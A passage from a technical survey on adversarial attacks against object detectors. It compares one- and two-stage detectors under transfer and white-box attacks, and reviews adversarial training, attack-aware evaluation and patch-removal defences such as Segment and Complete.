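The gradients of the losses may explain this. An untargeted attack that raises −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, has the same drawback as R-AP's objectness loss: it pushes least on the most confident proposals. A targeted attack lowers −log q, where q is the probability of the chosen wrong class. Its gradient with respect to that class's raw score has size 1 − q, which is 0.999 when q = 0.001 and 0.10 when q = 0.90. The targeted attack therefore pushes hardest on the proposals it has not yet changed, much as DAG does with its active set.

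This explanation is untested, and it would apply equally to the class scores of many one-stage detectors. The TOG results don't show a clear split between the families either. For both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the test by Nguyen and colleagues found that the vanishing attack, which can be seen as a targeted attack towards "background", did more damage than the untargeted one after a single step but less after ten. The number of steps may therefore matter as much as the type of detector.

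If the DetectSec finding does hold generally, comparisons that use only untargeted attacks overstate the robustness of two-stage detectors.

### White-box and black-box rankings

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the query-based attack EBAD against seven detectors, using 500 COCO images. They computed perturbations on each detector and tested them on all seven. The table shows what percentage of its clean score each detector lost. The last column comes from a separate test on all 5,000 images, with random noise of up to 10 brightness levels.

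| Detector | Backbone | Own perturbations | Perturbations from the other six (mean) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

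When each detector was attacked with perturbations made for it (a white-box attack), Faster R-CNN lost less accuracy than any of the one-stage convolutional detectors. When the perturbations were made for other models (a black-box attack), it lost more than any of them except RetinaNet. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone went from last place under white-box attack to first under black-box attack. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that white-box and black-box robustness are not correlated.

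The black-box column partly measures sensitivity to any disturbance. The two detectors that lost most to other models' perturbations, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, also lost most to random noise, and the two YOLOv3 models lost least to noise. The choice of surrogates also affects the results, because three of the six surrogates for each ResNet-50 detector shared its backbone. Counting only the three surrogates with other backbones lowers Faster R-CNN's mean loss from 10.0% to 8.9%, so sharing a backbone explains only a small part of its ranking.

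In the white-box column, the problem is that EBAD, limited to ten queries, works poorly on DETR. DETR ranks first there, losing just 8.0% to perturbations computed on DETR itself, barely more than to noise. Yet other white-box attacks have reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 26 detectors, several of which came with more than one backbone. Their results allow a comparison they do not make themselves, among three detectors whose ResNet-101 versions were not used to compute the perturbations. When the surrogates were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD, the ResNet-101 version of the two-stage Faster R-CNN lost 23.3%, and those of the one-stage RetinaNet and FCOS lost 23.1% and 24.3%. With two other sets of surrogates, the three detectors' losses were also within about a point of one another.

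The results agreed less closely with ResNet-50. Under a perturbation computed on YOLOv3 and GLIP, Faster R-CNN lost 13.8% and FCOS lost 9.8%. Still, the ResNet-101 results suggest that something other than the number of stages accounts for most of the difference between one-stage and two-stage detectors in such tests.

The newest detectors lost the least. With four surrogates, the one-stage RTMDet models lost 10–12% and Grounding DINO, another detector trained with text, lost 6–9%. But the much older YOLOv3 with MobileNet lost only 9.5%, so age alone does not determine how well perturbations transfer.

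### Physical attacks in simulation

PADetBench extends the comparison to printed patterns. Lian and colleagues placed 20 attack patterns for vehicles and people in CARLA, a driving simulator, and photographed them in the same positions, weather and light as unaltered objects. They also added images with traffic signs, which brings the total to 23 attacks. The main dataset holds 7,200 images per attack. They class 25 of the 48 detectors as one-stage, 15 as two-stage and 8 as transformer-based.

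Lian and colleagues measure an attack's success rate as the relative drop in average recall from the unaltered images. Average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. They suggest that the vehicle patterns worked better because they were optimised in three dimensions, while most of the patterns for people are flat patches.

Lian and colleagues found that the most robust one-stage detectors were EfficientNet, the YOLO series and RTMDet. Among transformer-based detectors, DDQ was notably robust. They did not single out any two-stage detector as especially robust. Detectors with high accuracy on unaltered images were not always robust.

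This result may reflect the age of the detectors rather than an advantage of one-stage designs, because most of the named models are recent. The benchmark's YOLO versions run from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 and YOLOX, whereas many of the two-stage entries are variations on Faster R-CNN. Lian and colleagues attribute the strength of the best detectors to attacks that lag behind new designs. The benchmark also uses fixed patterns, which their designers computed on particular models, and does not recompute them for each detector it tests. It therefore measures how well the patterns transfer, and an attacker who optimised a new pattern against YOLOv8 might do much better.

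### Why the studies disagree

The 2026 re-test of TOG by Winter and colleagues, on two implementations of YOLOv3, shows that a single model can be a poor representative of its family. They computed all the perturbations on the model published with TOG. The scores are mAP in percent.

| Version of TOG | YOLOv3 published with TOG | YOLOv3 from MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
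| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second most probable class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack removed 98% of the first model's accuracy and 22% of the second's, though both are YOLOv3. Most gaps between families in the transfer tests above are much smaller than this. Attributing a gap between families to the number of stages would require several separately trained models of each design.

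Backbones differ in most comparisons as well. YOLOv3 normally uses DarkNet-53 and Faster R-CNN uses a ResNet, so comparing the two detectors also compares their backbones. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their COCO experiments and found only small differences between heads.

The effect of input resolution is harder to separate from that of the detector's design. In their PASCAL VOC experiments, Li and colleagues ran SSD on 300 × 300 pixel images and Faster R-CNN on 1000 × 600 images. The larger images give the attacker almost seven times as many pixel values to change, but they also show the detector more detail. After adversarial training from an ordinary backbone, the lowest AP50 under any of the three attacks was 20.3% for SSD and 19.0% for Faster R-CNN. Starting from an adversarially pre-trained backbone raised these scores to 24.7% for SSD and 32.2% for Faster R-CNN. Li and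 colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher resolution rather than to its second stage.

In the same figures, the comparison depends on whether one looks at scores or losses. Faster R-CNN leads SSD by 7.5 points under attack, but it also leads by 11.5 points on clean images. Faster R-CNN keeps 46% of its clean accuracy and SSD keeps 42%. Both measures are valid. The score under attack matters to a user who needs to find pedestrians, while the share retained matters more to someone asking whether a design resists perturbation.

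Score thresholds affect any measure based on a detector's final boxes. Suppose an attack lowers one detector's confidence in a car from 0.95 to 0.55 and another's from 0.60 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second detector misses the car, although the first lost far more confidence. Detectors trained with different losses produce different ranges of scores, so the same threshold may be strict for one family and lenient for another. Lian and colleagues describe the 50 in their recall measure as a confidence threshold of 0.5, whereas the 50 in AP50 is an IoU threshold. If they did apply a confidence threshold, part of their ranking reflects how high each detector's scores normally are.

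Some attacks run directly on only one family. R-AP needs an RPN and Phantom Sponges needs a YOLO model, so a researcher can test the other family only by transfer. An attack may also run on both families but work better on one, for example if it ignores changes in Faster R-CNN's proposals. The number of steps can also favour some attacks over others. DPatch lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only 6% when Nguyen and colleagues limited it to ten steps, while the original version used up to 200,000.

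Equal values of ε do not ensure equal attacks either, because papers define ε differently and an attack may not use the whole budget. Nguyen and colleagues set the maximum change for EBAD at 10 levels. The average change was near that limit in the first steps but later shrank to about 5. As a result, Faster R-CNN lost slightly more after one query (24.3%) than after ten (22.4%).

### AP_loc, CSR and LPIPS

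Winter and colleagues proposed a common set of three measures to remove some of these obstacles. Two describe the kind of damage, and the third describes how visible the perturbation is.

AP_loc is the average precision with all classes merged into one. It falls when the detector misses objects, boxes move too far or false boxes appear, but not when only the labels change.

The classification success ratio, CSR, is

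CSR = (Σ_c TP_c) / N_GT

TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector both locates and labels correctly, and N_GT is the number of true objects. An object counts as correctly labeled if the most confident detection that overlaps it enough has the right class. If the detector locates eight of ten objects but labels only six correctly, the CSR is 0.6.

CSR is not fully independent of localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it that way. A detector that locates eight of ten objects and labels six correctly has a CSR of 0.6, and so does one that locates only six and labels all six correctly. Dividing the number of correct labels by the number of located objects would isolate the labelling, giving 0.75 for the first detector and 1 for the second. CSR also ignores false boxes, and is best read together with AP_loc.

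The table uses these measures to compare Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 under attacks that had access to the tested model. Each number is the percentage of the clean score that the detector lost. CAA and EBAD ran at ε = 30. Winter and colleagues ran EBAD with each of the two detectors as the victim, and the table shows the version that did more damage.

| Attack | Measure | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
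| CAA | mAP | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| CAA | AP_loc | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| CAA | CSR | 67.8 | 80.7 |
| EBAD | mAP | 74.5 | 72.5 |
| EBAD | AP_loc | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| EBAD | CSR | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| OSFD | mAP | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| OSFD | AP_loc | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| OSFD | CSR | 70.2 | 72.9 |

CAA and OSFD had almost the same effect on mAP but differed on the other measures. CAA mostly changed labels, and the detectors still found many of the objects, whereas OSFD severely reduced AP_loc. EBAD barely changed AP_loc, so its effect must be mainly on labels.

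Faster R-CNN lost more than YOLOv3 in eight of the nine rows, usually by a few points. The largest gap is in CSR under CAA, so the second stage did not protect the labels. But the two detectors again have different backbones, and the differences between them are small compared with the differences between attacks.

The third measure, LPIPS, compares the features that an image classifier (AlexNet, in this benchmark) computes for the original and the perturbed image. Identical images score 0. EBAD at ε = 50 averaged 0.62 and severely distorted the pictures, while CAA at ε = 30 scored 0.31. Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations that scored below 0.2 and noticed traces above 0.3, but they did not test this with other viewers.

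In the experiments, LPIPS followed the Euclidean length of a perturbation more closely than its largest pixel change. LPIPS scores also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for CAA at ε = 30, so an attack that is inconspicuous on average may be obvious in some pictures.

Comparing detectors at equal LPIPS would be fairer than comparing them at equal ε, but LPIPS might overstate how visible some attacks are. Attacks such as OSFD deliberately distort a network's features, and these distortions can carry over to other networks, possibly including the AlexNet used to compute LPIPS. However, Winter and colleagues inspected sample images and judged OSFD to be more noticeable than its small pixel changes suggest, which supports the LPIPS score for that attack.

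## Adversarial training of Faster R-CNN

Adversarial training is the most common defence against small perturbations. The trainer attacks the training images and teaches the detector to find the objects anyway. On PASCAL VOC, a good version raises the AP50 of Faster R-CNN under a strong white-box attack from almost zero to about 32%, but lowers AP50 on clean images by about 11 points. Several other published versions seemed more robust than they were because their designers tested them with weak attacks.

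### The training objective

Adversarial training combines the attacker's problem with ordinary training:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss at the current weights θ. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice the trainer alternates between the two, perturbing each batch of images with a few gradient steps and then updating the weights on the perturbed images. Each update changes the detector, so the trainer has to keep computing new perturbations.

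Adversarial training of a detector requires choosing which loss the inner attack should raise, because a detector has both a classification loss and a box loss, whereas a classifier has only one loss. If the attack raises only the classification loss, the detector may train on few images that displace its boxes. If it raises the sum, the gradients of the two losses can have opposite signs at the same pixel, and the resulting image may be a poor attack on both.

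### MTD and CWAT

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang studied which loss to attack in one-stage detectors. They found that a one-step attack on either the classification or the localization loss harmed both the class predictions and the fit of the boxes, but that the gradients of the two losses differed in size and were often misaligned.

Their method, MTD, therefore computes the two attacks separately. From a random starting point within the budget, it takes one FGSM step to raise the classification loss and another to raise the box loss. It then computes the total loss on both perturbed images and trains on the one with the higher total. For example, if the classification attack produces a classification loss of 2.5 and a box loss of 0.4, while the box attack produces 1.0 and 1.2, the totals are 2.9 and 2.2, so the detector trains on the first image.

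The table shows their results for SSD on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8, as mAP in percent.

| Loss raised during training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Box | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Stronger of the two (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

MTD beat training on the sum by almost 11 points under the classification attack and by 9 on clean images. Oddly, the detector trained on box attacks resisted the classification attack slightly better than the one trained on classification attacks.

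Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, objected that MTD's separate attacks may each leave one of the detector's tasks largely intact. They went back to raising both losses together, but changed how much each object counts. Their method, CWAT, raises

L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σⱼ [min(ℓ_cls,ⱼ, β) + min(ℓ_reg,ⱼ, β)]

Here C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of anchors matched to objects of class c, and j runs over those anchors. Suppose nine anchors match people and one matches a dog. In an ordinary average, the dog's anchor gets a tenth of the weight, so an attack can raise the loss substantially without affecting the dog. CWAT weights the two classes equally, so the dog's anchor gets half the weight.

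The cap β, set to 6, stops one badly misclassified object from dominating the loss. A classification loss of 6 means that the detector gives the true class a probability of about 0.25%. Pushing the probability lower does not increase the capped loss, so the attack shifts to the other objects.

On COCO, SSD trained with CWAT reached an AP50 of 14.2% under a ten-step classification attack, compared with 13.0% for Chen, Kung and Chen's own implementation of MTD. On PASCAL VOC, a version that capped the losses but did not balance the classes did as well as full CWAT. Chen, Kung and Chen attribute this to the small number of classes in a typical PASCAL VOC image, which leaves little to balance. The training also reduced SSD's clean score on COCO from 45.1% to 23.7%.

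### Retesting with smaller steps

Li and colleagues, whose adversarially trained detectors were used to compare heads in the previous section, retested both methods and also applied them to Faster R-CNN. They objected that the PGD attacks in the earlier tests used a step size as large as the whole perturbation budget, ε. With ε = 8, an attack that starts from the clean image and moves in steps of 8 can only leave a pixel value unchanged or shift it by 8. A step size of 2 allows nine possible values per pixel instead of three. Li and colleagues tried step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4 and ε/10, found that ε/4 did the most damage, and used it for 20 steps.

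Their attacks were also adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the defence and computes the gradient through the defended detector. This matters because a defence can stop perturbations computed for another model and still fail against an attacker who accounts for it.

The table gives AP50 in percent for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and FPN, on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8. "Plain" adversarial training uses perturbations that raise the ordinary sum of the detector's losses.

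| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |

All three kinds of adversarial training helped a great deal, but neither MTD nor CWAT improved on the plain version. The differences are around one point, no more than one might expect from training the same detector twice. The three methods were just as close on SSD, with 19.6% for MTD, 21.0% for CWAT and 20.7% for plain training under the classification attack.

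So the large advantage that Zhang and Wang found for MTD on SSD disappeared. The finer attack steps may explain some of this, but MTD may also have looked good partly because the detector it was compared with, the one trained on the sum, was badly trained. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, and that one reached only 38.7% on clean images. Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images, and their plain version reached 54.8%.

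The new scores are still upper limits, because a better attack on Faster R-CNN could lower all the figures in the table. Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that has become a standard test for classifiers, because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks only make sense for classification.

### RobustDet

The retest was much worse for RobustDet, a 2022 defence that Li and colleagues call AARD. MTD and CWAT leave the detector's design alone, while RobustDet changes it so that clean and attacked images can use different weights. A small extra network, the discriminator, judges whether the image has been attacked. It outputs a set of numbers π, which the detector uses to mix several versions of each convolution kernel:

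θ = Σᵢ πᵢ θᵢ

If the discriminator works, the detector can keep nearly all its accuracy on clean images and switch to more robust kernels under attack. The original RobustDet paper reported an AP50 of 41.5% for SSD under the classification attack, about twice what the other methods achieve in the retest.

Li and colleagues ran the published code and weights with the same budget of 8 and changed only the attack's step size. The defended detector's AP50 fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended SSD. On clean images, the defended detector scored 75.4%, almost the same as the undefended one.

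They traced the failure to the discriminator, which recognised perturbations built from large steps but missed those built from several small ones. When the discriminator mistakes an attacked image for a clean one, the detector presumably uses its clean-image kernels and is about as vulnerable as an ordinary SSD. The scores fit this explanation well.

In August 2026, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit reported a more favourable result in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They added RobustDet's mixed kernels and discriminator to a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, trained it on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16.

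| Faster R-CNN on BDD100K | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| With RobustDet | 19.8 | 6.2 |

An mAP of 6.2% at such a large budget would be a real gain if the attack were strong, but it probably was not. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also attacked the ordinary detector at smaller budgets, and at ε = 4 its mAP was still 18.7%, more than 60% of its clean score. Li and colleagues' 20-step attack at ε = 4 reduced the COCO-style AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone from 40.5% to 0.0%. The datasets differ, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

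They also don't report the step size and didn't vary it, although the step size is what broke the original RobustDet. Their result therefore doesn't show that RobustDet works better on Faster R-CNN than on SSD.

The drawbacks are clearer. The detector lost a third of its accuracy on clean images, which RobustDet's design is supposed to prevent. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit say that better training settings might recover some of the loss. They used RobustDet as a baseline for their own defence, so they had little reason to tune it heavily. The mixed kernels also made the model large, at 643 MB, compared with 350 MB for an ordinary Faster R-CNN and an ordinary Mask R-CNN together. The RobustDet model ran at 11 frames per second.

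### Starting from an adversarially pre-trained backbone

MTD, CWAT and RobustDet all start from a backbone trained on clean images, which Li and colleagues suspected was the main obstacle to robustness. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and the usual PASCAL VOC training set has only 16,551 images. ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain most backbones, has more than a million. Researchers have already published weights for classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet, so a detector can start from those weights instead.

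Their recipe has two steps:

1. Load a backbone that someone has adversarially trained on ImageNet.
2. Train the whole detector adversarially on the detection images, using the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the rate for the other layers.

The low rate lets the backbone adapt to detection without losing the robustness it already has. The detector's architecture stays the same.

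For the second step they use FreeAT, a cheap form of adversarial training. Ordinary PGD training runs the network forwards and backwards several times to build each perturbation, then once more to update the weights. FreeAT gets both from the same backward pass, which can supply the gradient with respect to the pixels as well as the weights. It processes each batch m times in a row. On every repeat it updates the weights and moves the perturbation by one step:

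δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε)

The method repeats each batch m times and makes m times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training. With m = 4, a 24-epoch schedule becomes six passes with four repeats per batch. Chen, Kung and Chen had already used the same shortcut in a fast version of CWAT.

With this recipe and plain adversarial training, Faster R-CNN reached an AP50 of 69.7% on clean PASCAL VOC images and 32.2% under the classification attack, which was the strongest of the three attacks. Both scores were more than 10 points higher than with a clean backbone.

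The choice of loss still made little difference. Under the classification attack, CWAT with the new recipe also scored 32.2%, and MTD scored 30.8%.

### Which part of the recipe matters

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with different combinations of backbone, optimiser and learning rate. In the table, "clean detector" means the backbone came from a detector trained on clean PASCAL VOC images. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the older optimiser that the earlier methods used.

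| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Clean detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Clean detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
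| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the backbone's starting weights. With SGD and the full learning rate, changing only these weights raised the score under attack from 19.0% to 29.0%. The other two changes added about three points.

A learning rate that is too high can remove most of the benefit of adversarial pre-training. With AdamW at the full rate, the adversarially pre-trained backbone scored only 21.2%, barely better than a clean one. The exact value is not critical, since rates between a hundredth and a tenth of the full rate gave 30.8% to 32.2%, though a fifth gave 28.5%.

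The frozen backbone is perhaps the most informative case. Its weights were never trained on detection images, attacked or clean, yet the detector scored 30.0% under attack. Robust features learned for classification evidently transfer to detection almost unchanged, and the RPN and RoI head can learn to use them.

Longer training did not make up for the lack of a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues adversarially trained a detector from a clean backbone for ten times as long, its score under attack levelled off far below that of the new recipe. Doubling the length of the new recipe didn't help either, with a clean score of 70.1% and a score under attack of 31.2%.

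One hypothesis is that a perturbation's effect grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. An experiment tested this by splitting a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about equal numbers of parameters, then adversarially training one half and freezing the other. At ε = 4, the network with a robust first half classified 38.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 9.9% for the network with a robust second half. This supports the hypothesis, but only for a classifier, and the split doesn't correspond to the boundary between a detector's backbone and its head.

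### What adversarial training costs

An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 80.4% on clean PASCAL VOC images, 10.7 points higher than one trained with the recipe. Plain adversarial training from a clean detector lowered the score by 21.9 points. On COCO, with ε = 4, the recipe lowered clean AP50 from 62.2% to 49.3%. Users get this lower accuracy on images that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority.

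The number of repeats in FreeAT gives some control over the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With two repeats instead of four, Faster R-CNN kept 75.7% on clean PASCAL VOC images and scored 25.7% under the classification attack. Both scores are much higher than those of MTD or CWAT with a clean backbone, and two repeats may be more sensible than four where attacks are rare. With six repeats, both scores were lower than with four.

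FreeAT's shorter training does not seem to reduce robustness. Full PGD training with ten attack steps per update gave 68.9% on clean images and 32.4% under attack, almost the same as FreeAT, but needed about ten times as much computation. The pre-training takes more computation. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses two or three attack steps per update, so it takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip this step, but a company that wants its own backbone has to run it.

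Even with the adversarial training recipe, an attacker can cut the detector's accuracy by more than half. An AP50 of 32% would be too low for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

### Better backbones

If most of the robustness comes from the backbone, a more robust backbone should produce a more robust detector. The COCO results for Faster R-CNN support this. Under the classification attack at ε = 4, adversarial training from a clean ResNet-50 gave an AP50 of 18.6%. Starting from an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 raised it by 6.9 points to 25.5%, and switching to an adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt-T raised it by another 6.9 points to 32.4%.

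ConvNeXt-T has about as many parameters as ResNet-50, but after adversarial training on ImageNet, it scored 48.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50. To separate the effect of pre-training from that of the network's design, Li and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T that other researchers had trained with a different recipe and that scored 44.4% under AutoAttack. This detector reached 29.8% under attack, 2.6 points lower than with the better pre-trained ConvNeXt-T. The new design therefore probably accounts for part of the gain over ResNet-50 as well.

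They then moved computation from the head to the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and cutting the channels in the RPN and RoI head from 256 to 192. AP50 rose slightly, from 32.4% to 33.3% under attack and from 55.4% to 56.5% on clean images. The detector had 38.5 million parameters instead of 45.3 million and ran at the same speed.

### Which attacks make good training images

For adversarial training in their February 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues attacked the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images in advance, then fine-tuned their COCO-trained Faster R-CNN on the attacked images for 20 epochs. They wanted to know which of the benchmark's attacks, such as OSFD (which distorts features) or CAA and EBAD (which change labels), produced the most useful training images.

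The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU of 0.5. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are the values of ε. OSFD and EBAD images in these columns come from Faster R-CNN.

| Training images | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 79.3 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 3.4 | 65.7 |
| Clean | 80.4 | 8.0 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| CAA 30 | 76.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
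| EBAD 50 | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 67.5 |
| OSFD | 74.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Phantom Sponges | 78.1 | 19.5 | 33.9 | 7.9 | 75.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 68.6 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA 30 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 69.8 |

OSFD was the best single attack to train on. The detector trained on it was also fairly robust to CAA and EBAD, but the detectors trained on CAA or EBAD lost about half their accuracy on OSFD images. They failed mainly at localisation. On OSFD images, the CAA-trained detector still found and correctly labelled 67% of the true objects, but its AP with all classes merged was only 45%.

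Phantom Sponges made poor training data because it adds the same pattern to every image, and the detector learned to handle little besides that pattern.

Training on a mix of OSFD and EBAD images made up for the weaknesses of each. With three quarters OSFD and one quarter EBAD, the lowest score on any attack was 62.1%, compared with 51.5% for OSFD alone, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Mixing OSFD with CAA helped less. Winter and colleagues attribute the benefit of the first mixture to the attacks' different aims, since one disturbs everything and the other changes labels. Perturbation strength may also matter, because the EBAD images used a budget of 50.

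They also recommend attacking every training image instead of mixing in clean ones. This advice is based on results for YOLOv3, and the Faster R-CNN results are less clear. With OSFD perturbations on only a quarter of the training images, Faster R-CNN scored 77.8% on clean images, 3.3 points more than with all of them attacked. Its score on OSFD images fell by 9.4 points to 58.0%, but its score on EBAD images rose by 4.2 points. The results for CAA support the advice more strongly, because cutting the share of attacked images to a quarter reduced the score on OSFD images from 38.0% to 12.9%.

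### Fixed attack images and recomputed attacks

The scores above 60% are not directly comparable with the 32.2% that Li and colleagues measured, because the two tests measure different things. Winter and colleagues tested the trained detectors on the same set of attacks as in their earlier comparison. This implies that they did not recompute the attacked test images for the new weights. An attacker with access to the trained detector would run the attack again.

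A YOLOv3 trained on EBAD images apparently adapted to a particular kind of perturbation. It scored 68.7% on clean images and 70.0% on images attacked with EBAD at ε = 10. A properly recomputed attack should not raise a detector's accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Fixed images may also explain why training on clean images seemed to increase robustness. After this training, the mAP of Faster R-CNN at ε = 10 rose from 8.7% to 19.8% on CAA images and from 28.9% to 38.0% on EBAD images. Winter and colleagues attribute the improvement to a closer match between the training and test images. But any change to the weights can weaken a perturbation computed for the old ones. OSFD, which transfers best, remained as damaging as before, which fits this explanation better than theirs.

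The training differs from the min-max objective for the same reason. The attack generates perturbations once, against the original detector, and they stay fixed while the detector trains on them for 20 epochs, so the procedure does not force the detector to resist new perturbations.

The results are still useful for one realistic case, where a company fine-tunes a public detector, as many do, and an outsider computes perturbations on the public version. Training on a mixture of strong attacks should help against that attacker. It is unknown how well the same detectors would withstand a 20-step PGD attack on their own weights, but this test would be easy and worthwhile to add to the benchmark.

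### Training against patches

The methods so far train on perturbations that cover the whole image, whereas a patch changes a small area much more strongly. *PBCAT* (2025) adapts adversarial training to patches by adding patch-shaped perturbations to the training images, with changes of up to 32 brightness levels in its tests on COCO. It worked on Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, in tests that included printed-clothing patterns and square patches. The method does not depend on the detector's structure, so it should also apply to other designs.

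Training on one kind of patch may not protect against another. *AdROD*, the August 2026 defence for autonomous driving, includes two adversarially trained detectors as baselines. In a test of attacks on stop signs, the detector trained on patches for hiding people did noticeably worse than the other, because both the object class and the patch type differed from those in its training.

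## Purification, detection of attacks and certified guarantees

Several defences, unlike adversarial training, do not change the detector's weights. Some clean the image before detection, some raise an alarm when the output looks suspicious, and some run extra computations to obtain a mathematical guarantee. Simple cleaning fails when the attacker takes it into account, and attackers have also evaded some alarms. The guarantees hold against every attacker, but so far they cover only tiny perturbations or single patches and exclude many objects.

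### Compressing and smoothing the image

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's pattern. *Segment and Complete* tested this defence on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and FPN. The attacker placed a square patch at a random position in each of 1,000 COCO images and optimised it for 200 PGD steps. The table gives AP50 in percent for 100 × 100 patches. An unaware attacker optimises the patch against the detector alone, while an aware attacker optimises it against the detector and defence together.

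| Defence | Clean | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the unaware attacker, but only a tenth of that lost to the aware one. JPEG rounds numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The aware attacker compresses the image as usual but computes the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. The same method defeated both kinds of smoothing.

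### Removing patches

Segment and Complete (SAC) finds the adversarial patch and blacks it out. A small segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The network was trained first on 55,000 attacked images and then on patches optimised to evade it.

The second part, shape completion, fills gaps in the network's mask. It blacks out every possible square that differs from the mask by at most a set share of the square's pixels. Suppose the limit is 20% and the network finds only the left 85 columns of a 100 × 100 patch. The true square differs from the mask by 1,500 of 10,000 pixels, or 15%, so SAC blacks out the whole patch, along with a narrow strip beside it. Shape completion is certain to cover the whole patch if the network's error is within the limit, but it does not prevent an attacker from pushing the error beyond it.

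SAC gained most of its robustness from training on attacks aimed at SAC itself. Under the aware attacker, AP50 was 18.7% with the first round of training alone, 40.5% with the second round, which used these attacks, and 44.0% with shape completion as well. SAC also kept most of its accuracy against circles and other patch shapes, although it was trained only on square patches. It was less effective against fainter patches.

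The evidence from real photographs is thin. In a test on 138 photographs of printed patches, SAC reduced the number in which Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's chosen object from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches were made using other detectors and rarely fooled Faster R-CNN even without SAC.

### Purification with diffusion models

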